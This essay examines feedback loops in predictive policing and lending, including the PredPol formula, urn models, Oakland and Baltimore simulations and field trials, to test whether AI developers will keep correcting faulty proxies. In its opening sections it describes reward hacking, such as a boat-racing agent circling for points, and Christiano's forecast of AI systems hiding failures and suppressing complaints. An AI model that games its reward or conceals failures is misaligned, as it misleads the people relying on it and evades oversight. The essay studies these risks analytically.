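# What feedback loops in policing and lending show about correcting AI systems that optimize a proxy

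## Proxies, feedback loops and the argument from continual correction

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they actually want. Police departments want less crime, and they count recorded crime. Lenders want borrowers who will repay, and they look at credit scores, which rank people largely by how they have handled past debts. Proxies are hard to avoid because the thing that matters is often slow to appear or impossible to count, and they can go wrong without anyone intending it. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm whose designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs and measured need by the cost of care. The algorithm favored white patients over Black patients, and fewer Black patients got the support they needed.

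Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of a software executive who pays developers for every drop in the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so the count falls, but the program still fails and customers are no better off.

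A predictive model is a formula fitted to past cases, and retraining means fitting it again after newer cases come in. A feedback loop occurs when the system's own decisions change the data later used to train or evaluate it. For example, police record crime where they patrol, and those records go into the next forecast of where to patrol. A related problem is selective labels, which are outcomes visible only for some cases because the decision itself hides the rest. A bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that applicant would have repaid.

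Developers of AI systems such as chatbots use proxies too. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgments to score the system's outputs during training. If the human judges tend to prefer confident answers, the reward model will tend to score confident answers highly, whether or not they are right. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward signal in ways the designers did not want. In a well-known example, an AI player trained to collect points in a boat-racing game circled one area, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

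Retraining a model does not necessarily correct its proxy. A crime forecast retrained on this year's arrests still uses arrests as the measure of crime. If those arrests depend on last year's forecast, retraining can carry the old error forward despite the new data.

### How decisions get back into the data

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the loops in them by where a decision re-enters the system. Let θ stand for what the decision-maker cares about, such as a person's ability to repay; x for the recorded features, such as a credit score; and y for the recorded outcome, such as repayment or default. A model f turns the features into a prediction, ŷ = f(x), and a rule turns the prediction into a decision, such as "lend if ŷ is above a cutoff". Both x and y are only proxies for θ, so the outcome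 data that people use to check a model can be as faulty as the features that went into it.

Lending can contain all five of the loops that Pagan and colleagues identify, sometimes at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending | Fault it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Past refusals change who applies | Unrepresentative data |
| Individual | The person's real situation (θ) | A loan, or the lack of one, changes the ability to repay | Accurate data about a world that earlier decisions made unequal |
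| Feature | The recorded features (x) | Repayment raises the credit score and default lowers it | Mismeasured features |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The lender sees outcomes only for approved loans | Unrepresentative data |
| Outcome | The result (y), before anyone records it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Mismeasured outcomes |

Some of these loops also have an adversarial form, in which people respond strategically to the decisions made about them. In an example of Goodhart's law, a loan applicant might open several lines of credit to look like a safer borrower without becoming one.

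Feedback is not bad in itself. Control engineers deliberately build it into machines, because a balancing loop damps disturbances, whereas a reinforcing loop amplifies them. Pagan and colleagues think it is more useful to ask where a loop settles, if it settles at all. They simulated a platform that had 1,000 users in two groups and recommended an item to anyone whose predicted interest passed a cutoff. In one run, the platform initially underrated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommendations brought in accurate new information about what people liked, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had disappeared.

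A different run had the opposite result. In this run, a recommendation itself made a click more likely, and the absence of one made a click less likely. The model started out unbiased, but retraining on the clicks shifted its estimates of interest until they were off by about 0.2, too high for one group and too low for the other, and they stayed that way. It still predicted clicks well, so it would have passed a test against its own data, which had shifted along with it. This is a simple case of a runaway loop, one whose estimates move away from the truth instead of settling near it, and it shows that such a loop can look stable.

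In a third run the platform saw clicks only from users to whom it had recommended the item, which is the selective-labels problem. Its predictions soon became accurate for the group it already favored but stayed poor for the other group much longer. Predictions for that second group eventually improved only because random noise led the platform to recommend the item to a few of its members. These are toy simulations of a recommender system, so they can't show how often this happens in a police department or a bank. They do show that the direction depends on whether the new data carry independent information about θ.

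### The argument from continual correction

A common reply to worries about AI systems that optimize the wrong target is that developers will keep correcting the target as its faults appear. Written out, the argument runs:

1. Proxies diverge from the goals they stand for.
2. The divergence shows up as failure, and minor failures come before catastrophic ones.
3. Somebody notices the failures and traces them to the proxy.
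4. Developers have reason to fix the proxy, and they do.

So the divergence stays small.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* contains the most direct statement of the argument from continual correction. It is an August 2019 interview with an AI safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Shah guessed, very roughly, at a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. His main reason was that gradual progress would let researchers correct systems along the way. He expected them to learn from early failures instead of patching the symptom and redeploying, and he said others would dispute this.

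Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the institutional part of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They argue that a system has to perform well in less critical jobs before an organization gives it a consequential one, and that a system that takes instructions too literally will fail in those earlier jobs. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, the response is "immediate shutdown and redesign". They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying, and point to self-driving cars, where companies with weaker safety records fell behind Waymo.

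Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that the divergence needn't be zero. People differ in their values and mostly get along, so the question is how much divergence is tolerable. Corporations pursue goals that don't match everyone else's, and society keeps the resulting problems more or less under control. Users also have an economic reason to avoid systems that stray from what they asked for. But Grace notes in passing that some side effects fall on other people. This is a serious gap in the fourth premise, because a developer has reason to fix what hurts the customer but may not have the same incentive when the customer is a police department and the harm falls on a neighborhood.

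Narayanan and Kapoor name social media feeds as an exception to their argument. When a car crashes, people can usually connect the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from feeds is so hard to attribute that even the research remains contested. Market pressure was arguably insufficient, and regulators were slow. Lending and policing look more like feeds than cars, because a wrongly refused loan or a patrol sent to the wrong street leaves no obvious evidence of the error.

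### The reply that correction follows the measurable

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the best-known opposing view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that people can measure easily over short periods, but much less useful for goals they can't measure, where progress depends on understanding why an action would lead to a good result. For example, he contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime. Machine learning widens the gap between the two because it can search through far more strategies for improving the measured result.

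Christiano writes that for a while people will recognize the problems with proxies, improve the measures and add ad hoc restrictions. Once the system grows too complex for people to correct by unaided reasoning, correction requires trial and error, which needs its own measure of success, so the original problem recurs with that measure. Eventually many systems optimizing simple goals work against the attempts at repair. In law enforcement, he forecasts that complaints will fall and the public's reported sense of security will rise, and that in time this will come from hiding failures and suppressing complaints. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano described a late stage at which humans have delegated so much work to AI systems that they can no longer reverse it, because almost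 all of those doing the work would not want them to.

Christiano offers this as a forecast of where existing tendencies lead, without a documented case. Wentworth is more specific about where correction breaks down. Sometimes incentives reward hiding the problem, as with the silent software, and sometimes nobody knows what to look for. Other harms are too slow for testing to catch. Leaded gasoline worked well in engines, and an experiment that revealed the damage would have had to run for decades at large scale, as its actual use more or less did. Wentworth concedes that organizations reward hiding problems all the time and that humanity has survived it, but he thinks this is because organizations could do only limited damage with twentieth-century capabilities.

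*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a reply to Wentworth, objects that he treats the possibility of correction as a given fact about our world, when it depends partly on choices made now. That seems right, and it makes the dispute more practical. If someone has to create the conditions for correction, it helps to know who has created them before and under what pressure.

### Policing and lending as a test

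Shah's main evidence that researchers fix problems was the work on fairness. He said people had noticed that AI systems were unfair, and there was now a great deal of research on fairness. Deployment continued in the meantime, which he thought was the correct decision because the benefits outweighed the harm. But his example documents only research on the problem, not repair of the systems in use. The summary of the same AI Impacts interview says historical case studies could change his mind about how the AI community handles problems.

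Crime forecasts and credit scores are useful tests of continual correction because their operators retrain or revise them and outsiders have documented the results. They are also easy cases. Narayanan and Kapoor report that most systems that predict people's behavior in order to make decisions about them use simple statistical models designed decades ago. Such models don't plot against their operators or exceed human understanding. So a good record of correction would not refute Christiano, who expects correction to work at this stage. A bad record would weaken the optimists' case more, because correction would have failed where it should have been easiest, though the failure might be due mostly to the institutions rather than the technology.

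Much of what each case shows depends on when the program began, when outsiders first warned about it, when someone first measured the fault, and when anything changed. A long gap between the start and the first measurement counts against the premise that people notice faults, while a long gap between measurement and change counts against the premise that developers have reason to act. The cause of the change matters as much as its date, because a vendor that finds and fixes its own error supports the argument far better than one that loses a lawsuit. Faults that nobody noticed have left no record, so the known cases will make noticing look more reliable than it is.

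The term "correction" also needs to be used carefully. Repair is a change that reduces the fault in the proxy itself, such as replacing cost with a better measure of illness in the healthcare case. Abandonment is ending the use of a system without fixing its fault, such as switching the healthcare algorithm off. Entrenchment is the continued use of a faulty proxy after its fault is known, under the same name or a new one, such as selling the algorithm to hospitals under another brand while still using cost as the proxy.

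Of the three outcomes, only repair is the kind of correction that the argument from continual correction relies on. Abandonment can be the right decision and may stop the harm, but it is no evidence that anyone knows how to build a better proxy, and it is possible only while people can still do without the system. A shutdown alone doesn't show whether a system has been repaired, abandoned or entrenched. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes how the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its operator took it down briefly and then redeployed it, and people went back to asking it factual questions. We can't tell whether that was repair or entrenchment without knowing what the operator changed before redeploying it.

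## How a patrol forecast comes to confirm itself

A patrol forecast ranks places in a city by how much crime to expect, and a police department uses the ranking to decide where officers go when they are not answering calls. PredPol, one of the largest vendors of these forecasts in the United States, was unusual in publishing its method, which is why much of the research on feedback in policing uses its formula.

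Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police districts into boxes 150 meters on a side, about the size of a city block. For each box n they calculated the expected rate of crime at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every earlier crime i on record in the box, and tᵢ is the time of that crime.

The background rate, μₙ, represents the box's chronic level of crime and is high if the box had many recorded crimes over the past 365 days. The rest of the formula comes from earthquake science, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Similarly, burglars often return to an area where they have succeeded. Each new crime raises the expected rate by θω, and ω determines how fast that increase fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, half of the increase would be gone after a week. The increase adds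 up to θ over all the following days, so θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. As long as θ is below 1, each chain of crimes dies out.

Nobody can see which burglaries are aftershocks, so the software has to estimate that too. It starts with rough values for μ, θ and ω, calculates the probability that each past crime was an aftershock of each earlier one, uses those probabilities to improve the values, and repeats until the values stop changing. In the Los Angeles trials, it did this at 4 a.m. every day with the latest records, and the 20 boxes with the highest rates went onto the officers' maps. The list changed slowly. In one division, 97% of the boxes were also on the next day's list, and 62% were on the list 30 days later.

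Every number in the formula comes from recorded crimes. The formula has no term for how many officers were in the box, so five thefts that officers came across on patrol count the same as five that victims phoned in. Mohler and colleagues do note that police might interrupt a chain of aftershocks, and that their model does not account for this. A box can rise in the ranking because it has more crime or because more officers were there to record it, and the ranking doesn't show which.

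### Oakland's drug records

To find out how far police records differ from actual crime, we need a measure of crime that doesn't come from the police. For most offenses, no such measure exists at the neighborhood level. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac found a substitute for drug offenses in Oakland, California. They combined a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics block by block, with a 2011 national health survey that asks about drug use. This let them estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the city.

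The estimates were fairly even across Oakland and mostly followed population density. In the 2010 police records, however, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where most residents were nonwhite and had low incomes. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the drug records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged squares that were already overrepresented in the police records. Black residents would have come under targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. At this stage the forecast only reproduces an old error in the records, without any feedback.

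They added the feedback in a separate simulation. Each day, they increased the number of crimes observed in the flagged squares by 20%, on the theory that officers who spend more time in a place find more crime there, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The ratio of the predicted crime rate in flagged squares to the rate elsewhere climbed well above its level in the run without the extra crimes, so the forecast put more and more of the city's drug crime in the squares it was already flagging. The simulation shows how the formula responds if officers find 20% more crime, but it can't show that real officers would, because the 20% was an assumption.

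PredPol objected that it did not use drug offenses or arrests in its predictions. Lum and Isaac replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that they had picked drug crime because it was the only kind for which they had an outside measure. Their records also included incidents that did not end in an arrest. The feedback result doesn't depend on their drug-use estimates, because even records that start out representative become unrepresentative once officers add more incidents from the flagged squares. Isaac (2018) adds in his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop*, that journalists had obtained emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offenses the company could predict for the San Francisco police.

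Still, the objection gives some reason not to treat Oakland as typical of how PredPol is used. About 65% of the incidents in the Oakland data involved possession, which has no victim to call the police, so most of those records probably exist because an officer went looking. The forecasts in the Los Angeles trials were for burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims. How badly the loop distorts a forecast should depend on the share of the data that comes from officers rather than the public, and a simpler model makes it possible to calculate this effect.

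### Two areas and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, colored by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the area of that color. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. A's share of the balls is both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

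The model assumes that officers in each area discover crime at exactly the true rate, so prejudice plays no part. Ensign and colleagues count the forecast as correct if patrols are proportional to crime, so that an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, so the correct split is half and half. In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a random value. That value follows a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves on the range from 0 to 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls of each color. With one ball of each color, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With more balls at the start, the final share is likely to be closer to the starting share. The two Oakland areas with the most incidents in Lum and Isaac's data had 609 and 379 on record. If crime in those two areas had been equal, an urn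 that started with those counts would settle at around 62%, give or take a point or two, and further patrolling would not bring it to 50%. An officer who chose between the areas by tossing a fair coin would learn that their crime rates were equal, because the visits would no longer depend on the earlier records.

Now let the rates differ slightly, with a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. The correct share for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. If the urn starts with equal numbers, 52.4% of the first new balls will be B's on average, which is right. But B then has more than half of the balls, so the officer goes there more often, and B's share of the next new balls is higher still. If x is B's current share, then

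B's share of new balls = 0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x)).

B's share of the new balls is 62.3% at x = 60% and 90.8% at x = 90%. This share is always higher than B's share of the balls already in the urn, so the urn can't settle at any split that still includes A. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share goes to 100% with probability 1, which means that all patrols end up in B even though it has only a tenth more crime than A.

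That result describes the very long run, and the drift toward it is very slow when the rates are this close. If the urn started with 100 balls of each color, the officer would still go to A about 30% of the time when B had a million balls. The drift is faster when the rates are further apart, and when old records drop out of the data, as they do from PredPol's one-year window. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions. They used estimated drug incidents in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82 a day, and gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the officer's visits converged on the busier area alone.

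### What reports from the public change

Reported incidents reach the police whether or not an officer is nearby, so they carry information that the patrols did not create. Ensign and colleagues gave discovered incidents a weight w and reported incidents the remaining weight, 1 − w. Let a and b be the true crime rates in the two areas, and suppose that officers and residents both record crime at those rates. If the officer goes to A a fraction x of the time, the average day adds

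- w·a·x + (1 − w)·a balls for A
- w·b·(1 − x) + (1 − w)·b balls for B

Only the discovered part depends on x. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones. Writing that out and collecting the terms gives

w(b − a)x² + [w(a − b) − (1 − w)(a + b)]x + (1 − w)a = 0,

and the long-run share is the root between 0 and 1. (Ensign and colleagues print the solution with a minus sign before the square root, which is correct only if A is the quieter area.)

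Let A be the busier of the two Oakland areas, so that a = 3.69 and b = 2.82. The correct share of patrols for A is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7%. If discovered and reported incidents have equal weight, w = 0.5 and the equation becomes

0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0

x = (−2.82 + √(2.82² + 4 × 0.435 × 1.845)) / 0.87 = 0.599

The busier area settles at 59.9% of patrols, about three points too many. If discovered incidents have 90% of the weight, w = 0.9 and

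0.783x² − 0.132x − 0.369 = 0

x = (0.132 + √(0.132² + 4 × 0.783 × 0.369)) / 1.566 = 0.776

Now the busier area gets 77.6% of patrols, which is 21 points too many. The same equation gives the other rows of the table.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Long-run share of patrols to the busier area | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 77.6% | 20.9 |
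| 99% | 96.9% | 40.2 |
| 100% | 100% | 43.3 |

Independent reports reduce the error but don't remove it. Even a 1% weight on reports keeps some patrols in the quieter area, and at equal weights the error is small. So this model predicts mild distortion for burglary, where most records come from victims, and severe distortion for drug possession. The error also shrinks if the two areas have nearly the same crime rate, but Ensign and colleagues point out that a forecast is then of little use, because its purpose is to tell busy areas from quiet ones.

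A department in this position would have trouble noticing anything wrong. Suppose it gives discovered incidents 90% of the weight and sends 77.6% of its patrols to the busier area. Then 77.6% of its new weighted records also come from that area, so the forecast matches them perfectly. Similarly, the recommender in Pagan and colleagues' simulation kept predicting clicks even after its estimates of people's interests had gone wrong. The argument from continual correction assumes that divergence will show up as failure, but here the forecast appears to succeed.

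A department could catch this by keeping reported incidents separate from discovered ones, instead of adding them together as PredPol's formula does. The reported incidents alone would still split 56.7 to 43.3, so the two kinds of record would disagree.

### Throwing records away

Ensign and colleagues also worked out a fix, in which the department discards discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit the area. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B.

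Discarding records this way sounds wasteful, but it removes the bias from patrols. Discovered incidents in A arrive at a rate of a·x, and keeping a fraction 1 − x of them leaves a·x(1 − x). In B they arrive at a rate of b(1 − x), and keeping a fraction x leaves b·x(1 − x). Both results contain the factor x(1 − x), so the remaining records are in the ratio a to b however patrols are divided. If crime is equal and patrols split 90 to 10 between A and B, the ratio of A's records to B's is nine to one before filtering and one to one afterward. Survey statisticians likewise give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Reported incidents don't need the filter, although Ensign and colleagues adjust the weights of these reports so that those from the unvisited area count in full.

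The filter discards much of the data: 82% of what officers discover in the 90-to-10 example with equal crime. A department also has to know how it allocated its patrols. But because the filter works on the data before they enter the forecasting software, nobody needs access to the vendor's code.

Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm with the Oakland data. On each simulated day, the algorithm trained on the previous 180 days of incidents, and the chance that police went to an area was proportional to its predicted crime. They simulated a year 300 times. Without the filter, the busier area's share of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct 56.7%. With the filter, the share still fluctuated, but around the correct value.

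The filter would be only a partial repair, because recorded crime remains the proxy. It removes the error that patrols add to the records, but no other error. It works only if the incidents that officers discover and residents report track the true crime rates in every area. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and cite considerable evidence against it. If two areas have equal crime but residents report 60% of it in one and 30% in the other, the first will have twice as many reports, and correcting for patrols can't remove that difference because patrols didn't cause it.

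*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, to test how much differences in crime reporting matter. The researchers chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 urban districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. They generated artificial crimes to match each district's rate of victimization, removed the ones that victims would not have reported, and trained a PredPol-style model on the rest. The data included no crimes discovered by police, so patrols could not influence the predictions. Predicted hot spots still moved away from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, and toward districts where people reported more, including some with only medium crime. The test was close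 to a best case for the model, because the artificial crimes were generated with the same kind of formula that the model used to predict them.

The Bogotá result complicates vendors' defense of their data. PredPol and the makers of HunchLab, a competing product, had told critics that they did not train on arrests, and HunchLab's makers said that their crime data came from victims. Leaving out arrests is a good answer to the worry about feedback, as the table above suggests, but it doesn't make the remaining records a fair measure of crime.

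Correcting for differences in reporting is also difficult. A department would need to know how often people report crime in each neighborhood, but the main American survey of crime victims publishes figures only for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas. The direction of the error is hard to guess too. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which assaults with a Black victim and a Black offender had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, so a department could not simply assume that poor or Black neighborhoods underreport crime.

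### Baltimore, day by day

The urn model has two areas whose crime rates never change. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used actual crime records from Baltimore, where the police began using predictive tools around 2018. They also asked whether a forecast like PredPol's does worse than the method it replaced, which the Oakland study had left open.

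That older method is hot-spot policing, in which departments map where crime has recently clustered and send officers there. The researchers compared PredPol with two such maps. One used only the past month of crimes, and the other went back a year, as PredPol did, but gave recent crimes no extra weight.

The simulation ran for 300 days from January 1, 2019. On the first day, each method had the full record of earlier crimes for its period. After that, it received only the crimes that simulated officers detected and, in half of the settings, a random 40% of all crimes to represent reports from the public. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether public reports were included, and the data (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and ran each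 of the eight resulting settings 20 times.

PredPol did best when results were averaged over the whole period. Officers who followed it detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It spread officers most evenly across neighborhoods in six settings and had the smallest gap in police share between Black and White neighborhoods in five. The one-month map was the least accurate in six settings and the least even across neighborhoods in all eight. These results weaken the case for blaming the feedback loop on the software, because the simpler statistical mapping that came before it also has a loop.

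The trends over time look worse for PredPol. Patrols became more concentrated in particular neighborhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with the one-month map, and in three with the one-year map. PredPol had the highest accuracy in half of the settings on the first day, but by the last day the one-year map was ahead in six. Semsar and colleagues think a longer run might also change the fairness ranking.

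A likely reason is that PredPol's aftershock term gives extra weight to the most recent crimes, so the crimes officers found yesterday strongly affect where they go tomorrow. The one-year map used the same period of data, but in it yesterday's discoveries are a small addition to a large stock of older records. The aftershock term lets PredPol respond quickly to a real burst of burglaries, but it also makes PredPol respond quickly to the results of its own patrols. A department that tried both methods for a few weeks would probably prefer PredPol and would see little sign of the later trend.

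PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when it used only aggravated assaults. When it used all crimes, they shifted toward White neighborhoods in most settings, and the neighborhoods that most often received a larger share of police than of crime included majority-White Mount Vernon and Canton. The Oakland pattern therefore doesn't hold in every city, because a feedback loop amplifies existing differences in recorded crime, and those differences vary with the city and the type of crime.

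The racial gap did not always grow, either. In the settings where it narrowed, one group's neighborhoods had more police at the start and patrols were drifting toward the other group's. If such a drift continues, the gap closes and then reopens in the opposite direction. An auditor who checked while the gap was narrowing would see improvement and might conclude that the system was correcting itself.

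Semsar and colleagues could measure all this because they had a full list of the crimes in their simulated city, including those that nobody detected or reported. A police department never has that list. Even the simulated list was only a stand-in for actual crime, since it came from Baltimore's police records and would carry over any bias from earlier policing. They also applied the same 40% reporting rate to every neighborhood, which leaves out the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá.

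They also left out deterrence, as did the Oakland simulation and the urn, so in all three additional officers find more crime but never prevent any. Developers of forecasting software have objected to this omission, because the purpose of sending patrols to a hot spot is to prevent crime. If patrols do prevent it, recorded crime in a flagged box should fall, the box should drop down the ranking, and the officers should move on, which would make the loop a balancing one. Real patrols probably both find more crime and prevent some. Which effect is larger depends on the type of crime and on what officers do when they get there. A simulation can't settle that, because its designers have to assume the answer when they build it.

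## Whether the policing loop ran outside simulations

Recent academic writing often presents PredPol as a real-world case of a feedback loop. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) uses it as a teaching example and says the software sets its parameters from the previous 180 days of crime data. Ensign and colleagues used that window in their simulation, but the Los Angeles trials did not. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the loop among the risks of forecasting tools that police already use, and cites only the same simulation study for it.

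A real deployment can produce a runaway loop only if its forecasts send patrols where they would not otherwise have gone, the extra patrols raise recorded crime there, and the extra records raise later forecasts. The loop does not form if officers ignore the forecasts. If patrols mainly deter crime, the loop is balancing, because more patrols lead to less recorded crime and lower later forecasts.

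### Whether officers followed the maps

The best evidence that forecasts can change where police patrol comes from trials that Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes on a map. Officers received one of the two maps at random, and neither they nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers patrolled the boxes in their spare time during their shifts and logged each visit on their car's computer. Over 510 test days, they spent an average of 617 minutes a day in the software's boxes and 552 in the analyst's.

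In the Southwest division, only 27% of the analyst's boxes were also on the analyst's next map, and only 3% were on the map 30 days later. The software's list changed slowly, so it sent officers back to the same places much more often. A runaway loop requires this repetition, but a forecast based on a year of data would repeat itself even without feedback.

We know much less about what happened outside the trials. In 2021 The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, analyzed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police jurisdictions and asked the departments for records of when officers had visited the boxes. Only two supplied any, and one of them supplied records for just two days. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. The sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, used them for a general sense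 of where crime was occurring. Police in Decatur, Georgia, however, said the software helped them decide where to patrol.

The one department with usable records was in Plainfield, New Jersey. Its officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in about ten months of 2018, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. So few visits could hardly have started a feedback loop, but they made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared the 23,631 predicted locations that officers had not visited with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent.

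That number makes the software look worse than it was. A prediction counted as correct only if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted box during the predicted shift of nearly 12 hours. The software made about 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it was predicting. There were 336 such crimes, so even a perfect forecaster making that many predictions would have been right only about 1.4% of the time, or slightly more where boxes overlapped. The share of crimes the software anticipated is more informative, and The Markup's account of the method puts it at 34 of the 336, or 10%.

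PredPol usually answers such tests by saying that patrols deter the predicted crimes, so a crime may not have occurred because the police acted on the prediction. This is a fair objection in a city where officers follow the maps, and it makes accuracy very hard to measure there. The objection is weak in Plainfield, where the results barely changed when the reporters added the 129 locations that officers had visited back into the analysis.

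### Whether patrols raised recorded crime

The simulations assume that more officers find more crime, but results from Los Angeles pointed slightly the other way. Mohler and colleagues found that the software's boxes contained 4.7% of the Southwest division's burglaries and car crimes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and 3.9% on days when they had the software's. If patrols had been adding crimes to the records, the share should have been higher on the days they used the software's map. But the difference is only eight crimes (46 against 38), which could easily be chance.

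The same comparison supports the company's claim about accuracy. When each map was measured on days officers weren't using it, the analyst's boxes in Southwest contained 2.1% of crimes, less than half the software's share. In two divisions of the Kent police in England, where nobody patrolled the boxes, the software predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst did.

The best-known result of the trials is that patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by plotting each day's crimes against the minutes that officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing the software's days with the analyst's. On the software's days, every 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, from about 58. The effect on the analyst's days was about half as large and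 not statistically significant.

This does not prove that the software prevents crime, for two reasons. First, the draw randomized which map officers used but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers visited boxes when they had no calls to answer, and they have less free time on days with a lot of crime, which could produce the same pattern without any deterrence. Second, the software's advantage over the analyst is uncertain, because the two effects differ by about 0.5 crimes per 1,000 minutes, with a standard error of nearly 0.7. Foothill had 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days, though a difference of a few percent would be hard to see in numbers this small.

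The trials were not independent of the company, either. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2021), an outside economist, found a better comparison in an unnamed American city of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the city added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes its maps were based on, so officers began receiving different boxes. The software kept calculating boxes the old way but no longer showed them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers saw before the change with similar boxes that they would have seen afterward if the city had not made it.

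Sending police to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, and the crime did not appear to move to neighboring boxes. But recorded traffic incidents, which usually enter the records because an officer decides to stop someone, seemed to go up. For serious violent crimes, arrests of white people fell, which widened the gap in arrests between Black and white people. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

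Older experiments with ordinary hot spots had similar results for serious crime. In *General Deterrent Effects of Police Patrol in Crime "Hot Spots"* (1995), Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled the police presence in half of 110 Minneapolis hot spots for a year. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Calls are a useful measure because they come mostly from the public, so officers who look harder don't increase them directly. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a field experiment in Pittsburgh, also found that extra patrols in predicted hot spots tended to reduce violent crime.

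The results from Philadelphia were less clear. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts there to use forecasts in one of three ways or not at all. Property crime fell where a marked car patrolled the predicted areas, but those areas were so small and had so few crimes that the statistical evidence was weak.

The feedback loop in the simulations depends on the assumption that more patrols produce more crime records. This is much more plausible for traffic stops and drug possession than for burglary and robbery, where more patrols probably lead to fewer records, if they affect records at all.

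### Arrests in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler studied arrests from the Los Angeles trials in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler, the two PredPol co-founders from the earlier paper, were by then also directors of the company. The three compared the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on the software's days and on the analyst's days. They found no significant difference (p = 0.70, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time). The result was similar for arrests inside the boxes.

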